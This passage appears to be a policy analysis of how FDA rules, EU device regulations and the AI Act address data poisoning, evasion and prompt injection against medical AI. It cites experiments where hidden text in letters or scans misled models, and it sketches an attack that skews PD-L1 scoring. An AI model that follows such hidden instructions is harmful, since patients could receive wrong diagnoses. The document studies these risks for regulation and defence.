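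A company that applies to sell such a device must show that it has processes to keep the device reasonably secure. It must also give the FDA a list of its software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. These requirements apply at the time of application, so they do not cover a product cleared before the law took effect until the company needs a new clearance.

Section 524B doesn't mention poisoning or evasion. It clearly covers an intruder who alters scans in transit across a hospital's network. It is less clear that it covers a clinic that submits an altered photograph of a mole to an insurer, because the clinic exploits a weakness in what the classifier has learned and doesn't break into anything.

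Manufacturers must also follow the FDA's quality rules, whether or not their devices connect to the internet. Since 2 February 2026, these rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that builds risk management into the design and production of devices. The consultancy Exponent (2026) reports that the FDA's new inspection manual, in effect from the same day, has a section on cybersecurity.

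The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), final guidance from February, recommends ways to meet these duties, including threat modelling, security testing, cryptography, data integrity checks, and logs. The guidance is not binding, and "should" in it indicates only a recommendation. A company can choose another approach that satisfies the law.

### The FDA's draft on AI devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) deals more directly with attacks on machine learning, but it is a draft marked "Not for implementation". The threats it lists include data poisoning and model evasion, according to the law firm Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. Another firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*,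 explains that the FDA wants companies to address these threats when they apply to sell a device covered by section 524B. The draft therefore treats evasion as a cybersecurity matter, which would help settle the question about the altered mole photograph.

The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* gave the final version second-tier priority. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has now made it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The final version will still be a recommendation.

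Retraining can introduce poisoned data after the FDA has cleared a device. The law already allows a "predetermined change control plan", in which a company describes future changes and how it will assess them. The company can then make those changes without a new application, which is useful for classifiers that need regular updates. To keep poisoned data from spoiling the assessment too, a good plan would use test data that nobody who contributes training data can alter.

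### Software outside the FDA's device rules

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a device. Congress excluded some programs that support doctors' decisions. To be excluded, a program must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, according to the law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). It must also let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

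A classifier that reads scans therefore remains a device, but a program that reads referral letters and suggests treatments to doctors may not be one. Such a program can still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in a letter. The exclusion relies on the doctor to catch bad advice, but most physicians in the neurocritical care experiment made at least one harmful decision when using a hostile assistant. Although that assistant might not have qualified for the exclusion, the result gives reason to doubt that a doctor's review is enough protection.

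Tests that a laboratory develops for its own use are also largely outside the FDA's device rules. The FDA issued a rule in 2024 to regulate them as devices, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025, and the agency withdrew it that September. These tests remain subject to CLIA, the federal rules for clinical laboratories. A laboratory must establish that its test is accurate and precise, but CLIA doesn't specifically require it to test its software against attacks. A contamination check that a hospital laboratory wrote for its own blood counts would probably fall under CLIA, but a company that sold the same check to other laboratories might need FDA clearance.

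Whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its developer intends it for. A chatbot sold to diagnose pneumonia is a device, but a general-purpose chatbot doesn't become one just because a doctor uploads an X-ray to it. Most of the commercial models that researchers misled with hidden text and altered images were general-purpose, so the FDA had not reviewed them as diagnostic products.

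As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service could find no generative-AI device that the FDA had authorised for sale. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two products that draft reports on chest X-rays and have received "breakthrough" designation. The designation speeds up development and review but does not permit sale. Like the models in the hidden-text experiments, both products interpret images and write text about them.

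In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that suggests assessing generative-AI devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. It also notes that manufacturers may have to monitor both their product and the general-purpose model it is built on. This would matter if the supplier changed that model and the new version was easier to mislead.

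### European device law and the AI Act

Two EU regulations already apply, one to medical devices and one to in-vitro diagnostics, which are tests on specimens such as blood or tissue. Both require manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art in risk management and information security, and to specify IT security measures, including protection against unauthorised access. Neither regulation mentions poisoning or evasion.

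The regulation on in-vitro diagnostics also partly covers accidental contamination. Manufacturers must set criteria for collecting and handling specimens, and must control known substances that interfere with the result. A well-known example is drip fluid, which can contaminate a blood sample taken from the same arm as the drip, though manufacturers cannot ensure that nurses use the other arm.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including data poisoning and inputs designed to make the model err. The Act also requires technical documentation that describes the tests and the metrics for robustness. It does not specify which attacks to test or what score to reach.

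The guide to adversarial machine learning by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST provides common terms for comparing the FDA's draft with the Act, but it creates no legal duties.

| NIST term | FDA's 2025 draft | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Model evasion | Adversarial examples or model evasion |
| Data poisoning | Data poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Model poisoning | Not listed separately | Model poisoning, meaning corrupted pre-trained components |
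| Privacy attacks | Model inversion and theft, data leakage | Confidentiality attacks |
| Indirect prompt injection | Not listed | Not named, but arguably an input designed to cause a mistake |

The FDA's list also includes overfitting (learning chance patterns in the training data), bias and declining performance. An attacker can cause these faults, but they often occur by accident.

A medical device is high-risk under the Act if AI is the product itself or a safety component, and if device law requires an independent certifier, called a "notified body", to assess it. Most diagnostic software needs this assessment. A test that a hospital makes and uses itself generally doesn't, so it appears to fall outside these duties, much as laboratory-developed tests fall outside the FDA's device rules.

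The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices and in-vitro diagnostics. A product already on the market by then will usually be exempt until its design changes significantly.

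These duties may not apply to medical devices even in 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed separate changes to device law so that the Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply to devices directly. The Commission could instead add AI requirements through device law. Parliament and the member states must agree before the changes can take effect.

Once the high-risk duties apply, hospitals will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning often goes unnoticed for longer, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months could lose the evidence before anyone suspected an attack.

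The EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct adversarial testing. The tests are meant to find large-scale "systemic" risks, so a model could do well on them and still miss a tumour because of a sentence hidden in a scan.

### A cancer test in practice

*AI driven pre-regulatory validation of PD-L1 analysis in lung cancer* (Makhlouf, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can treat an attack as a risk to patients. PD-L1 is a protein that some tumour cells carry. Doctors use the share of tumour cells that carry it to help decide whether a patient with lung cancer is likely to benefit from immunotherapy, with important cut-offs at 1% and 50%. A pathologist marks the area to examine in an image of stained tissue, and the software then counts the cells.

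The software's scores agreed well with a pathologist's on 30 slides (correlation 0.97). But small errors matter near the cut-offs, so a pathologist must score the slide by hand if the software's score is below about 5% or between 40% and 60%. For other scores, the pathologist reviews the software's result and accepts or rejects it.

This precaution works better against small errors than against an attack. Suppose a slide has 1,000 tumour cells, 650 of which carry PD-L1, so the true score is 65%. If an ordinary error makes the software miss 150 of the 650, the score falls to 50%, and the pathologist scores the slide by hand. If an attacker makes it miss 300, the score falls to 35%. That is below the 50% cut-off but outside the range for manual scoring, so the pathologist's confirmation is the only remaining safeguard against a wrong result.

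An attacker could also interfere with the pathologist's confirmation of the score. The software marks each cell on the image as positive or negative, and the pathologist uses these marks to judge the score. Makhlouf and colleagues recognise that an attacker could alter the coordinates of the marks as well as the score.

They recommend researching known attacks, identifying any that could harm a patient, and treating each as a safety risk under both the EU regulation on in-vitro diagnostics and ISO 14971, the standard for managing risks from medical devices. Developers must then reduce the risk as far as possible. Precautions include protecting the training data, keeping it separate from the test data, and running the software in the cloud to limit the danger to the hospital's network.

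Unlike many studies of diagnostic software, the paper treats poisoning and evasion as part of product safety. But it reports no test in which anyone altered a slide or corrupted the training data, so it doesn't show how well the precautions would work.

### Should adversarial testing be compulsory?

Abtahi and colleagues say regulators rarely require tests of robustness against attackers. They want such tests, including tests of resistance to poisoning, before a product goes on sale and throughout its use. They also want companies to monitor for poisoning and report suspected manipulation.

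Their complaint is fair for the United States. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service, most of them because they were "substantially equivalent" to a product already on the market. A comparison with an older classifier does not in itself show that either one resists attacks. Their claim that EU law also lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing is only partly right. Article 15 requires measures against poisoning and evasion where appropriate. It does not prescribe a test, but a developer would struggle to show that the measures worked without one.

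Regulators prefer to require evidence in proportion to risk. The FDA's discussion paper considers both how independently a generative-AI device acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) endorses this two-part approach but warns that badly judged rules could discourage investment and delay patients' access to useful products. The Chamber represents device makers, so it has an interest in lighter rules. Its argument still has some force, because a program that formats reports does not need the same evidence as one that diagnoses cancer.

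A compulsory pass mark could also make some products worse. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so a company that used it just to pass a test might cause more missed diagnoses than it prevented. EU device law allows for this kind of trade-off by requiring manufacturers to reduce risks only as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

Choosing the test would also be hard. An attack that changes thousands of pixels has no equivalent for a classifier that reads three blood values. A fixed attack would soon be out of date, and companies could design their products to resist only that attack. Testing resistance to poisoning is harder still, because the developer has to corrupt a copy of the training data and retrain the model. Even a good result would not show that the original training data were clean.

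These are good arguments against a single pass mark, but weaker ones against any duty to test. A risk-based system needs some estimate of the risk, and past incidents can't provide one for attacks that hospitals may be unable to recognise. In its cybersecurity guidance, the FDA accepts that past data cannot give the probability of an attack and recommends instead assessing how easily someone could exploit a weakness, which an adversarial test measures for evasion attacks.

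A more sensible rule would require companies to test their products against the attacks in their threat models and publish the sensitivity they found, without setting a minimum score. Hospitals could then compare classifiers before buying one. The testing would cost companies money. A weak test could also make a product look safer than it is, so companies would have to report how much the attacker knew and how large the attacker's changes were.

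People disagree about whether the FDA needs new powers to do more. According to the Congressional Research Service, the GAO recommended in 2024 that the agency identify the legal changes it needs to oversee AI devices, and Congress has since asked whether it needs more authority to monitor them after sale. Others consider its existing powers adequate. The FDA may not need a new law to make testing of internet-connected devices compulsory, because section 524B lets it add cybersecurity requirements by regulation. Such a rule would still not cover laboratory-developed tests or general-purpose chatbots.
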